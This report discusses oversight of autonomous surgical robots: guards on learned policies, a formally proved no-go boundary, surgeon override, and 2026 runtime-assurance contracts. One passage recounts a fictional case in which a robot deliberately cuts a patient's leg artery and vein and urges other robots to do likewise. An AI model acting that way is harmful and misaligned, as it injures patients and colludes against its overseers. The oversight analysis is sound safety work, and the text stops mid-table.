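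On an artificial abdomen, two general-purpose models each failed all 20 attempts. One moved erratically and dangerously. The other sometimes began to pull before it had a secure grip, or acted before the surgeon was ready for the handover. A smaller specialised network completed 10 of 20 attempts, and 17 after Mazza and colleagues added a component that recognises the phase of the task.

That component computes a probability for each phase and uses the probabilities as weights:

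*movement = sum over phases of (probability of the phase × movement for that phase).*

Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to "hold", which calls for no movement, and 30% to "retract", which calls for 10 mm. The arm then moves the weighted average, 3 mm. As with STAR's blended commands, averaging can produce a movement that neither phase calls for. A guard would set the movement to zero until a sensor confirmed that the surgeon's grasper had closed on the bowel.

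Other groups already put the rules for transitions outside the network. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges. A learned policy carries out short skills, while a protocol written by people determines when the next skill may start, how to verify the result and how to recover. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) uses one expert demonstration to extract skills for removing damaged tissue, and specifies conditions that must hold before and after each skill, based on images and the robot's position. Such conditions are close to a contract's guards and guarantees. They depend on correct perception, but engineers can read them and test them one by one.

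The most demanding test so far was in live rabbits. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to remove the appendix with two robotic arms and an electric cutting current. Sensors on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments recorded the demonstrations. Kim had suggested this source to Krywko a year earlier, because Intuitive would not release the motion data from its robots. The policy completed the operation in three of four animals.

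A surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key, because the network meant to recognise the phases failed with the endoscope in the operating room. The controls on the cutting current are the clearest example yet of a guard around a learned policy's most dangerous output. The policy could request the current but could not switch it on by itself. The request had to exceed a threshold and occur twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, someone had to have armed the system, and an operator had to permit the activation.

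### A declared operating domain

SRT-H achieved its perfect score under a narrow set of conditions. In the training data, people had cleared the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. A third arm held the organ almost upright, and the camera did not move. Hansen and colleagues left out about 10% of the organs because the artery branched or crossed the duct. The organs had no circulation and did not move with breathing, although SRT-H also coped with red dye that imitated blood.

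A contract should declare these conditions as assumptions and state who or what checks each one. Software can verify that the camera has stayed still. For now, the surgeon would have to confirm that there are two separable tubes and that neither is the main bile duct, because a network trained only on normal anatomy has no examples of the exceptions.

The domain includes the equipment as well as the patient. The rabbit robot's phase recognition failed when the endoscope changed. Mazza and colleagues' policy, though, had trained only on artificial bowel and still succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on real pig bowel outside the body. Because it is hard to predict which changes a policy will tolerate, a contract should list the conditions engineers have tested it under and treat everything else as outside the domain.

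### A signal that calls for the surgeon

Some departures from the domain appear only during the operation, so the policy needs an uncertainty signal that can trigger a handover. SRT-H's correction flag would raise too many alarms to serve as that signal. Suppose the robot needs a correction at one decision in ten, and the flag is right 95% of the time whether or not the robot needs one. In 1,000 decisions, the software would raise the flag for 95 of the 100 that need a correction and for 45 of the 900 that don't, so about a third of the 140 alarms would be false. With a decision every three seconds, the surgeon would have to take over about every 21 seconds.

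Repeated failure would be a more useful trigger. If the robot has corrected itself three times on the same clip without getting closer, it could withdraw the tool and call the surgeon. Three is an arbitrary number, and engineers would have to set the limit from trials. A contract could also require the arm to stay still unless Mazza and colleagues' network gives one phase a probability of at least, say, 95%. However, networks often assign high probabilities even for images unlike any in their training data, so this threshold needs testing on unfamiliar cases too.

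### A new version needs a new approval

A bone mill keeps the same program until its manufacturer changes it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a copilot should keep learning while in use, and The Robot Report and Krywko both describe SRT-H as able to learn from spoken feedback. A robot that learns during an operation may finish it with a different policy from the one the surgeon approved at the start. It would be safer to record corrections during surgery, retrain the policy afterwards, and test the new version before using it on a patient. The contract would name the approved version, and the robot would not enter autonomous mode with any other.

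The test has to measure the robot's behaviour. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in simulation and found that those with lower error on recorded movements tended to behave less safely when they controlled the robot. A manufacturer that relied on the error figure alone could release a new version that had lower error but was more dangerous.

Changes outside the network can matter as much. The sensors on Yee and colleagues' first set of instruments reported depth about a third of a second later than orientation. In simulation, a policy trained on data corrected for these delays lifted the appendix 81% of the time, compared with 19% without the correction. A firmware update that changed a sensor's delay could therefore break a policy even if the network were unchanged. The approval should cover the model together with its sensors, their software and the arms.

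### Testing in simulated operating rooms

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, where SRT-H originated, use simulation to expose robots to unfamiliar situations. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports a November talk by the computer scientist Mathias Unberath. His group builds a three-dimensional replica of an operating room from recordings of a real one and renders it from where a robot's cameras would be. In the example, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects after an operation. The researchers tried many variations in software, then ran a selected version on a physical robot in a mock operating room.

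The method bears directly on the operating domain, although clearing a room is much easier than clipping an artery. Unberath argued that a robot with a fixed plan needs evidence of accuracy, whereas one that chooses its own actions also needs evidence from the range of anatomy, events and rooms it may encounter. He also showed part of a gallbladder operation that he said a robot had performed on a live pig. That would be an important step beyond the eight organs, though the report gives no success rate. (*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), from another project, describes humanoids removing gallbladders from two live pigs, but surgeons controlled them from a console.) No trial of a policy like SRT-H in human patients seems to have been published.

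Simulation makes it practical to do the many runs needed to assess rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 3,000 runs without one. Yee and colleagues simulated 16 runs of 15 seconds each for every design. That was enough to reject poor designs, but a design with no failures in 16 runs could still fail about one time in six.

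Running a simulator more times doesn't correct errors in how it models tissue. Wachs (2026) notes in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* that simulators are often only as good as the data behind them, and Yee and colleagues used theirs only to compare designs because simulated soft tissue remains unreliable. Simulation is therefore better at finding conditions to exclude from the domain than at proving that the remaining conditions are safe. If the robot clips the wrong tube in simulation whenever smoke covers a third of the image, the contract can include a guard against smoke before anyone tries the robot on an animal.

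## A proved no-go boundary, and whether a robot may overrule a surgeon

Simulation covers only the runs that engineers carry out, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible run if the model behind it is accurate. In 2013, engineers from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon completed such a proof for a no-go boundary on a robot for skull-base surgery. With most of the robots described so far, the surgeon limits what the machine may do. A no-go boundary instead lets the software block a movement that the surgeon is trying to make, which raises the question of whether a surgeon may always override the robot.

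### Flat walls around a tumour

The surgeon and the Johns Hopkins robot hold the same tool. A sensor measures the force of the surgeon's hand, and motors move the tool at a speed proportional to that force. An arm of this type is too stiff for a person to push, so the software can block a direction by commanding no movement in it, as Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007) explain in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*.

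Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the safe region with planes that act as invisible walls. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) describes three zones for each wall. The tool moves freely in the safe region until it is within a distance *D* of the wall. Within *D*, it slows as it gets closer. Beyond the wall, the factor that converts force into speed is zero.

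The first version of this rule kept the tool inside the walls in tests, but it slowed every movement near a wall, even a movement away from it. The designers then wrote a second rule, which removes only the part of the movement that heads for the wall:

*speed removed = (1 − d/D) × speed towards the wall,*

where *d* is the tool's distance from the wall. At the edge of the slow zone the software removes nothing, and at the wall it removes everything. The designers had noticed that the calculation behaved irregularly where walls meet at a sharp angle, but they weren't sure whether this mattered in practice.

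### A logic for software and motion

Software changes its commands in steps, but a tool keeps moving between the steps. To describe both, Kouskoulas and colleagues used *differential dynamic logic*, which one of them, André Platzer, had developed. The model of the robot is a loop:

1. The surgeon applies any force, which may grow or shrink at any rate.
2. The software decides how much to slow the tool.
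3. The tool moves until the software reacts again, for at most a set time ε.

The property to prove is

*safe → [ctrl] safe.*

Here *ctrl* is the loop, and the square brackets mean "throughout every possible run of". If the tool starts on the safe side of a wall, it stays there whatever the surgeon does. To prove this, the engineers had to show that the tool being on the safe side is an invariant of the loop.

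An extension of the logic can also express "for every wall in the list". Without it, the engineers could have proved the software safe for three walls but would have needed a new proof if a surgeon drew a fourth.

In the first model, the software reacts instantly and is proved safe for a single boundary. The proof is correct, but no such robot can be built, because the actual software takes up to 18.2 milliseconds to read its sensors, compute and send a command.

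### The delay in one dimension

Suppose a tool is 3 mm from a wall with a slow zone 1 mm thick, and the surgeon's hand slips with enough force to move the tool towards the wall at 100 mm a second. The tool travels 1.82 mm in one cycle of 18.2 milliseconds. The table compares the designers' second rule with a version that accounts for the tool's movement over the next cycle.

| Start of cycle | Second rule: distance and speed | Predictive rule: distance and speed |
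|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 mm, 100 mm/s | 3.00 mm, 100 mm/s |
| 2 | 1.18 mm, 100 mm/s | 1.18 mm, 65 mm/s |
| 3 | 0.64 mm beyond the wall | At the wall, 0 mm/s |

Under the second rule, the tool is still outside the slow zone at the start of the second cycle, so the software allows full speed, and the tool jumps the whole zone before the software reacts. For a steady push at speed *v*, the rule is safe from any starting point only if

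*v × ε ≤ D.*

With a 1 mm slow zone, the limit is about 55 mm a second. Kouskoulas and colleagues note that whether a real tool would cross the boundary depends on the zone's thickness, the delay and the robot's top speed.

The predictive rule calculates before each cycle where the tool would end up, and slows it if necessary. The tool always stops in time if the software keeps to

*allowed speed × ε ≤ d.*

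In the second cycle, the allowed speed is 1.18 mm divided by 0.0182 seconds, or 65 mm a second. The full version also allows for a surgeon who pushes harder during the cycle. If the speed would grow at a rate *a*, the software multiplies the movement by

*k = d / (v × ε + ½ × a × ε²)*

whenever this is less than 1. Kouskoulas and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of movement relative to a wall. Four need no correction, for example because the tool turns back before it arrives. The other three need a value of *k* that lets the tool touch the wall without crossing it.

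### Walls that meet at a sharp angle

The predictive rule was proved safe for one wall, but a counterexample showed that it is not always safe for several. The software corrects the movement for one wall at a time, starting each correction from the result of the previous one. Where two walls partly face each other, the correction for one can push the tool through the other.

Suppose a floor and a sloping wall meet at 60 degrees, and the tool slides down the slope into the corner at 10 mm a second. To protect the floor, the software first removes the downward part of the movement, which leaves 5 mm a second along the floor and into the slope. It then removes the part that heads into the slope. The remaining movement is 2.5 mm a second down the slope, which takes the tool through the floor. The designers had already seen the irregularity, and the proof attempt showed that it could let the tool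 cross a protected boundary.

To repair this, the final version returns to multiplying the movement instead of subtracting part of it. It scales the whole movement by one factor between 0 and 1, the smallest that any wall requires. If a movement stays on the safe side of a flat wall, a shortened version does too, so slowing the tool for one wall can't break the guarantee for another. To avoid the first version's fault, the software applies the slow zone's extra resistance only when the tool is heading mainly towards the wall.

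The resulting theorem covers any number of flat walls, at any angle, in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases, one for each combination of ten ways to compute the resistance, seven kinds of movement and two outcomes when the software compares the results. It has 156,024 steps, which a laptop checked in 70 minutes.

The repair makes the walls less pleasant to work against. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) describes a hard-stop version with a single wall that let the tool slide along it, but the surgeon felt no warning before contact. The final version gives a warning, but the tool sticks at the wall.

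### What the theorem assumes

The table lists the theorem's main assumptions about the robot and the patient, with a guard that a contract could attach to each.

| Assumption | If it fails | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|
| The tool starts on the safe side | The theorem gives no guarantee | Check the position before switching on a wall |
| The software reacts within 18.2 ms | The tool overshoots | An independent timer that stops the motors |
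| The motors follow speed commands almost instantly | The tool needs extra distance to brake | A margin based on tests of the arm |
| Only the tip matters | The shaft can press on tissue outside the region | Separate limits for the shaft |
| The walls are in the right place on the patient | The tool can cut what the wall should protect | Repeated checks of the registration |

If the second assumption failed and the computer once took 40 milliseconds instead of 18.2, the tool in the second cycle of the earlier example would end up 1.4 mm beyond the wall. If the third failed and the arm could slow down at only 5,000 mm/s², the tool would travel another millimetre while stopping from 100 mm/s.

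Flat walls also fit anatomy poorly. The region they enclose can't bend around a nerve that projects into it, so the surgeon has to give up a whole corner of the workspace to protect the nerve. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (Li, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) instead describes boundaries built from detailed models of the anatomy. The software handled a model of almost a million triangles 180 times a second and improved both the path and depth of cuts in skull-cutting experiments. But the evidence for it comes from simulation and experiments. The 2013 theorem would not carry over to a curved surface unchanged, because the argument that a shortened movement is still safe depends on flat walls.

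### A wall in the wrong place

Accurate registration is the assumption most likely to cause harm if it fails, because the algorithm cannot detect registration errors. *Image-guided cochlear access by non-invasive registration* cites earlier studies in which skull-base surgery needed sub-millimetre accuracy. A camera-based navigation method had a mean registration error of 1.43 mm on deceased donors, according to *CTA-based classification of occipital artery course variations at the atlanto-occipital interval*. Suppose a surgeon draws a wall 1 mm in front of a nerve, and a registration error shifts it 1.43 mm towards the nerve. The tool could then cut about 0.4 mm into the nerve without crossing the wall or violating the theorem.

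If the error goes the other way, the robot stops the surgeon short of the tumour, as firmly as it would stop a dangerous cut. A wider margin protects the nerve but puts more of the tumour out of reach.

Abbott and colleagues tested how people work against misplaced guidance. Volunteers used a stiff robot that guided them along a curve, but in some trials they had to leave the curve to reach a target or avoid an obstacle. Stiffer guidance made them slower and slightly increased their errors. They could still push their way off the path, but a completely hard wall would have stopped them.

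A different problem can arise if the navigation system corrects the registration by a millimetre during the operation, because a tool near a wall may suddenly be on the wrong side of it. Applied literally, a factor of zero beyond the wall would then stop the surgeon from withdrawing the tool as well as from advancing it. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe most of a remedy in their plans for more complicated boundaries. The software can safely remove a wall at any time, and it can add one at the start of a cycle if the tool is on the safe side. A contract could treat a shifted wall as a removal followed by an addition, so that the wall returns only after the surgeon has withdrawn the tool.

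The Mako, the bone-cutting arm that the surgeon moves by hand, goes further and stops enforcing a boundary it can no longer locate reliably. Stryker's *MAKO TKA System Surgical Guide* (2016) describes a speed limit on the markers attached to the bone. If they exceed it, because the leg has slipped or a marker has come loose, the system cuts the power to the saw, sounds a warning and disables the boundary until the leg is steady. The surgeon can also check that the markers haven't shifted by touching a small metal divot in the bone.

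### Should the surgeon always be able to override?

A no-go boundary doesn't interfere with the surgeon's veto. The surgeon can stop the skull-base robot at any moment by letting go, because it moves only when the surgeon applies force. But the surgeon has no authority to move the tool past the boundary.

There is a good case for a boundary that no surgeon can push through. The surgeon drew it before the operation, with the scan in view and time to think. A later push against it may come from a slip, fatigue or a misread image. A robot that holds the boundary follows the surgeon's considered decision over a momentary movement. An override that is too easy to use would remove this protection when the surgeon needs it most.

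However, the plan may be out of date. A vessel may start to bleed just behind the wall, or the surgeon may see through the microscope that the registration is wrong. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) concludes that surgeons must have the option to override a robot's corrections to their movements. The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted to rule out control in name only, such as a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. In surgery, it means the surgeon needs enough time and information to reach a judgement and act on it.

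What surgeons must do to supervise a robot depends on its level of autonomy. With a no-go boundary, at level 1, they need to be able to override it and have the means to judge when they should. At level 2 they watch the robot and intervene, and at level 3 they have to understand a proposed strategy well enough to approve or reject it. The demands also vary within a level, since surgeons need to check a boundary that software has learned to place more often than one they drew themselves, and watch a robot that sews soft bowel more closely than one that mills bone.

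Ficuciello and colleagues allow one possible exception, which they call "restricted unconditional autonomy". If an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) bursts, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve the plan. They suggest that it might then be right to give the surgeon only a brief chance to veto, or no power to stop the robot. The need for speed justifies a brief veto much better than it justifies none, because waiting for approval always delays treatment, while a stop button causes no delay unless someone presses it. Removing the veto makes sense only for an action that is more dangerous half-finished than finished or never begun, and even then the contract could define "stop" as going to the nearest safe state.

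Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, reject such exceptions for now. Their HOT-Bot framework (humane, oversight and transparency) requires that the surgeon can control, override and stop the robot at all times. They rely on the precautionary principle, arguing that while nobody knows how autonomous robots will fail, a person with full power to intervene is the safest protection. This argument is especially strong when applied to learned systems, because a surgeon may recognise a situation that was missing from the training data. Jones and Bramstedt also want a robot to alert the surgeon when it is uncertain, which would help the surgeon decide when to override it.

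Jones and Bramstedt support their framework with two fictional cases. In one, a robot misses a cancer while no surgeon is involved. In the other, a robot deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to the leg during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same. The first case supports having a surgeon present, although the surgeon might have missed the cancer too. The second supports no-go boundaries at least as well as it supports oversight. Scissors close in a fraction of a second, before most people could react, but a software boundary around the vessels that the robot's own policy can't change would block the cut. Jones and Bramstedt describe their framework as an ethical scaffold and leave the engineering to others.

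In *Dyadic Partnership(DP)*, Navab and Jiang (2026) want to replace the hierarchy with a partnership in which surgeon and robot discuss their plans and agree on what to do. Their best argument is that no human could follow every variable of a future robot with many arms, sensors and energy sources in real time, so a right to override would often mean overriding blindly. If the robot displays its plan, the expected outcome and its uncertainty, the surgeon can judge whether to accept or correct the plan. At a no-go boundary, the display could show that the nerve is 1 mm behind the wall and that its position is uncertain by 0.7 mm, which would give the surgeon the information that Ficuciello and colleagues consider essential.

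Partnership is incomplete as a rule about authority, however, because two partners can disagree while a tool pressed against a wall has to either move or stay where it is. Navab and Jiang discuss negotiating control but give no rule for a disagreement that lasts. They do accept that the clinician may override the robot and is still accountable, so their partners are equal in planning but apparently not in the final decision. A contract could adopt the same division by requiring the robot to present its reasons and letting the surgeon decide.

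### A second deliberate act

A force sensor can't distinguish a surgeon's slip from a decision to go further, because both produce a push. A separate command, such as a button press, can distinguish them because a slipping hand is unlikely to press the button at the same moment. None of the three papers specifies whether an override should require such a command.

Some engineers avoid the question by making the boundary yield. Abbott and colleagues describe boundaries for teleoperated robots that resist the surgeon but let the instrument through if the surgeon persists. For stiff arms like the skull-base robot, they doubt that a boundary that yields is still a no-go boundary. *SoftNash* (2025) has a single setting that runs from a hard fixture to one that passes the surgeon's movement through unchanged. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) varies the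 stiffness of its guidance with the model's uncertainty, so the guidance could yield more where uncertainty is higher. That is appealing for a path learned from a few examples. In front of an artery, though, a yielding boundary has the same weakness as STAR's weighted commands. The outcome depends on how hard the surgeon pushes, so a violent slip may get through where a careful attempt would fail.

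The Mako has a separate command, *Free Mode*, that releases the arm from the boundary. If the surgeon selects it during cutting, the system shuts off power to the saw before removing the boundary. The surgeon can therefore always free the arm, but can't take a running saw across the boundary. Another function restores the boundary afterwards. Shutting off power first works well for bone, where a stationary saw does little harm and the surgeon can finish the cut with an ordinary saw. It would work less well at a bleeding vessel, where the surgeon may need electric current beyond the boundary to seal the vessel.

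In a patent application, Wojcik, Otto and colleagues describe an arm that changes its control mode when the tool crosses an "exit boundary", so the movement itself serves as the command. That seems reasonable when the surgeon is withdrawing a tool from the bone, which is usually safe, but it is a poor way to permit a deeper cut.

Fewer overrides are needed if the robot restricts only the directions in which it is more accurate than the surgeon. In *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics*, Larby, Kershaw and colleagues (2025) built a guide that holds a drill on the planned axis and leaves movement along the axis to the surgeon. A surgeon who feels the bone give way can stop or withdraw without needing anything from the software. The planned axis can be wrong, so the surgeon would still need a way to release the drill from it.

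For walls that block movement altogether, the 2013 proof suggests how to design an override. Because the software can remove any wall without affecting the guarantee for the others, the surgeon doesn't have to switch off the whole system to get past one of them. A contract could set these rules:

1. Pushing alone never opens a wall.
2. A separate command opens one wall, which the display identifies together with the structure behind it.
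3. The opening applies only while the surgeon moves the tool; an autonomous task still has to stay inside the original walls.
4. The wall returns when the tool is back on the safe side.

The action the second rule requires has to be quick, ideally a single press, because a surgeon dealing with a bleed can't work through a menu. The third rule prevents an exception made for a surgeon from also applying to the robot.

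### Who answers for the result

Jones and Bramstedt assign ultimate accountability to the surgeon. Navab and Jiang also want the clinician to answer for decisions, but they admit that when control is shared, it may be unclear whether the clinician, the system or the manufacturer is at fault. Ficuciello and colleagues base blame on whether the surgeon fulfilled the duties of control. A surgeon who neglected them may be responsible for harm that careful supervision would have prevented, while one who fulfilled them can point to the other people involved.

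Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, argue that surgeons will supervise more as they operate less. They oppose shifting responsibility to the robot, and they also warn against loading too much of it onto one party. (They place most of today's surgical robots at level 3, which conflicts with the count of FDA-cleared devices, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

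The approach of Ficuciello and colleagues fits a no-go boundary best, because several people contribute to its final position. The surgeon draws the boundary, the navigation software positions it, someone confirms the registration, and the manufacturer guarantees the delay. If the boundary is 2 mm out of place and the surgeon cannot override it, it makes little sense to blame the surgeon for the tumour left behind. With an override, the surgeon takes on responsibility for what happens beyond the boundary, but whoever caused the original misplacement is still responsible for it.

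Fault is hardest to assign when a surgeon could have overridden the wall but trusted it. People tend to defer to machines, and Ficuciello and colleagues want training to counter this. Whether the surgeon was at fault would depend on what the display showed, so the log needs to record the estimated registration error and any warnings, along with who drew the wall, who confirmed it and who opened it. A log that recorded only "boundary active" would make the surgeon look negligent even if the screen had shown no sign of a problem.

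## Two contract proposals of 2026: deadlines, veto rights and safe stopping

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 come closest to a written contract for an autonomous system, but neither is about surgical robots. The Runtime Assurance Contract, from September, governs AI agents that carry out consequential tasks in software, such as preparing a medication order. ARC-2, from November, covers autonomous robots in general and extends the ARC proposal, whose rule for suspending a robot's permission did not name a safe state for the robot to wait in. The Runtime Assurance Contract is more exact about who may permit an action and how soon they must answer, while ARC-2 has more on how a machine should stop.

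### The six parts of a Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, starts from a gap between testing and permission. A benchmark measures how well an agent performs, and a software protocol limits which tools it can use. Neither determines how new evidence in the middle of a task should change what the agent may do. The contract fills this gap with six parts, written as a tuple (an ordered list):

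*C = ⟨B, K, Π, H, E, G⟩.*

The last column of the table translates one entry of each part for a robot that stitches bowel, as STAR does.

| Part | What it specifies | Possible entry for a stitching robot |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, autonomy boundary | Whether the verdict on a proposed action is *allow*, *require review* or *deny* | Move the tool above the tissue: allow. Fire the needle: require review. Cut tissue: deny |
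| *K*, component eligibility | Whether a component may do a given task in the present context (1 or 0) | The tissue tracker may plan stitches on bowel, but only in the tested version |
| *Π*, transition policy | What happens next, given the current state, the latest output and the evidence | If a marker has moved more than 3 mm, scan the tissue again |
| *H*, human authority and capacity | Accountable role, owner of the safe fallback, credentials, veto rights, review outcomes, response deadline, queue length and reviewer load | The console surgeon may veto any stitch, answers within 20 seconds while the tool waits, and supervises only one robot |
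| *E*, evidence schema | What the log records at each transition | Stitch 7: scan, plan version, gate results, reviewer, decision and reason |
| *G*, hard gates | Conditions that must all hold before the action | Both layers of bowel are in the jaw |

The transition policy chooses among eight options.

| Transition | Effect | For the stitching robot |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | Runs an eligible component | The planner computes the next stitch |
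| Verify | Updates the evidence | The camera scans the tissue again |
| Retry | Repeats a step | The tracker searches again for a lost marker |
| Switch | Selects another component | A backup tracker takes over |
| Escalate | Requests human authority | The display asks the surgeon to judge a fold in the tissue |
| Defer | Holds a safe state | The tool waits outside the tissue |
| Act | Releases the action | The needle fires |
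| Stop | Ends this course of action | The robot abandons the stitch |

In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs. The first transition is *retry*, which refreshes the list. The order still needs a clinician with the right credentials who can answer in time, so the next transition is *escalate* rather than *act*. Once the agent has used up its fixed retry budget, it can only escalate, defer or stop.

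The part on human capacity is the most useful for surgery. It requires the named responsible person to be able to respond in time. A surgeon supervising three robots would fail this condition if all three needed a decision at once. If a required review isn't completed by its deadline, silence never counts as approval, and the agent has to defer or stop.

Two of the rules would need changes in an operating room. The first is that an approval covers exact versions of the context, rules, component, input and output, and lapses if any of them changes before the action. This prevents someone from approving one version of a document and releasing another. But a surgical camera may produce 30 images a second, so an approval tied to the exact input would last about 33 milliseconds. A surgical contract needs a tolerance instead, such as STAR's 3 mm limit on tissue movement.

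The other rule keeps an approval valid after the reviewer has left. This makes sense for a medication order, because the clinician has finished the review. A surgeon who approves a row of stitches still has to watch the robot sew them, so the robot should move only while the surgeon is present.

### One failed gate blocks the action

Each gate returns 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or "unknown". The permission rule is

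*permit = (the transition is "act") and (every applicable gate returns 1).*

An unknown result therefore blocks the action just as a failure does. If the sensor in the stitching tool stops reporting, the needle can't fire.

The common alternative is a risk score, which adds up weighted warning signals and blocks the action only when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii takes an example from a software vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the three signals on a surgical robot were lost tissue tracking, smoke in the image and a weak grip on the needle. If the robot lost track of the tissue but had no other warning signal, it would score 0.45 and could still fire the needle.

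Zabolotnii proves that the two methods make identical decisions exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided the signals are yes-or-no, both methods use the same detectors, and each signal sometimes occurs alone. Here the threshold must therefore be 0.25 or less, which means any single warning blocks the action.

Five rules follow from the design:

- A learned component cannot authorise a consequential action or change its own limits.
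- A failed or unknown gate blocks the action.
- Low confidence may reduce autonomy, but high confidence never replaces an independent check.
- If the required reviewer is unavailable, the agent defers or stops.
- A missing log entry is an operational failure.

The third rule is the opposite of STAR's blended control, in which high confidence gave the robot a larger share of the motion.

These rules work well for starting an action but could be dangerous if a robot also needed permission to keep holding something. If a full disk prevents logging, the robot should not make the next stitch, but its clamp should stay closed. Zabolotnii warns that blocking by default can cause harm, for example by delaying care. In surgery, the gates should apply to changes such as moving, cutting or releasing, but not to maintaining a grip.

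### Evidence from coding agents

Zabolotnii tested the permission rule on coding agents that propose changes to files. Of 174 constructed cases, 87 contained a fault that the rule should have blocked or sent for review. The vendor's weights let 80 of them through. The gates let 7 through at first and none after Zabolotnii improved the detectors using the same cases. A score with the best possible weights and threshold did exactly as well as the gates.

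The more informative test used 124 cases that an AI model had written without seeing the gates or the earlier cases. The gates let through 35 of 79 faults. Without those that were artefacts of the test or outside what the detectors were supposed to catch, the figure was 16 of 62, about a quarter. Strict rules for combining warnings don't help when no detector gives a warning. Likewise, every gate on a surgical robot would miss bleeding behind the bowel, where the camera can't see it.

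In another test, the full contract chose the expected transition in all 18 sequences of events. A version that accepted old approvals after the context or rules had changed was right in 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available was right in 16. The contract also matched the labels of two AI judges on all 72 proposed actions in a final set, but so did a separately written program with the same functions. None of those actions ended in *defer*, the transition a surgical robot would need when its surgeon is busy. The tests support the logic of the rules, but none involved a moving machine.

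The *stop* transition is also incomplete for a robot, because it ends a course of action without specifying any movement. If the agent stops a medication order, the patient doesn't get the drug, but a robot that stops partway through a stitch may leave a needle halfway through the bowel.

### ARC-2: withdrawing authority without stopping

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, give the example of a robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. If the robot loses its authorisation halfway and stops at once, it may injure the patient. They therefore treat withdrawing authority and stopping motion as separate acts, and ask designers to weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing.

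When monitoring detects a serious enough deviation from certified behaviour, the robot follows a graduated protocol:

1. **Fallback control.** The robot loses its full authorisation but continues in a restricted mode.
2. **Less speed and autonomy.** It keeps only what it needs to reach a safe intermediate state.
3. **Completion to that state.** It returns the patient to a supported position, for example, or sets down a load.
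4. **Handover.** It asks a qualified operator to take over and reports its state, the reason and what the handover requires.
5. **Controlled stop.** It stops if nobody takes over within the permitted time.
6. **Emergency stop.** A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the permitted area may require immediate removal of power, whatever the stage of the task.

The authorisation has to specify the operator's qualifications, the longest acceptable response time and what happens if nobody is available. Eide and Holt give no time limits for the steps and have not tested the protocol. They work for a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so they have a commercial interest in the protocol.

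This order suits a fault that software detects while a robot is carrying someone, but not a surgeon's veto. If the surgeon vetoes a stitch because the needle is heading for an artery, completing the stitch first would defeat the veto. A surgical contract should require the robot to stop the vetoed motion first. The robot may continue to hold tissue or press on a vessel, but any further movement needs the surgeon's approval unless the contract already defines it as part of the safe state. The handover can also begin immediately, because a surgeon is already watching.

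ARC-2's recovery process is too slow for use during an operation. A suspended robot first works with a person confirming every consequential action, then goes through a supervised trial and an audit. After a single veto, the surgeon's approval of a new action should be enough. Repeated vetoes of the same kind could trigger the longer process after the operation. ARC-2's principle that software may reduce a robot's authority automatically, but only a person may expand it, does apply directly to surgery.

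### Stop categories and power-off

For the physical stop, Eide and Holt rely on IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three stop categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots summarises on the *Stop Categories* page of its manual.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate loss of power, without a controlled slowdown | Off |
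| 1 | Controlled slowdown | Off once the machine has stopped |
| 2 | Controlled slowdown along the planned path | On |

The stop categories are not numbered in order of safety. An arm's motors can still maintain a force or follow moving tissue after a category 2 stop, but not after a category 0 or 1 stop, when the arm needs mechanical brakes to stay in position.

Removing power from a robot is not always safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a 2026 feasibility study, avoids category 0 because a humanoid that lost power would fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds a monitor that estimates throughout the task whether the robot could stop safely from its present position. A surgical robot could make a similar check before it enters a state in which pausing is dangerous. For instance, another instrument should already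 be controlling the flow before the robot removes the only clamp on a vessel.

*ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a research robot with two instrument arms and a camera arm. The veto and the power-off have separate buttons. The veto is the supervisor's stop button, which works through a safety relay that doesn't depend on the control software. It brings all three arms to a category 2 stop, and they can move again only after a separate reset. In tests, the tool travelled another 1.46 mm when stopped from 20 mm a second and 7.76 mm from 100 mm a second, then drifted by no more than 0.014 mm. Each arm's handheld control panel also has an emergency stop that cuts power to that arm.

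The veto button withdraws the robot's permission to continue, and the robot may need power to comply without harming the patient. The power-off button is the last resort for an arm that does not respond to the veto. A contract should therefore keep the two commands separate and require that the team be trained to use the veto first.

The ARTS stop button doesn't turn off the unit that supplies the electric cutting current, which has its own switch. A surgical veto should stop the arm and cut the current with the same press.

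### Three vetoes, three safe states

The right response to a veto depends on what the instrument is doing. The table gives one possible rule for each of three situations, and the cutting current goes off in all three.

| Situation | Arm | Jaws | Before the task continues |
|---|---|---|---|
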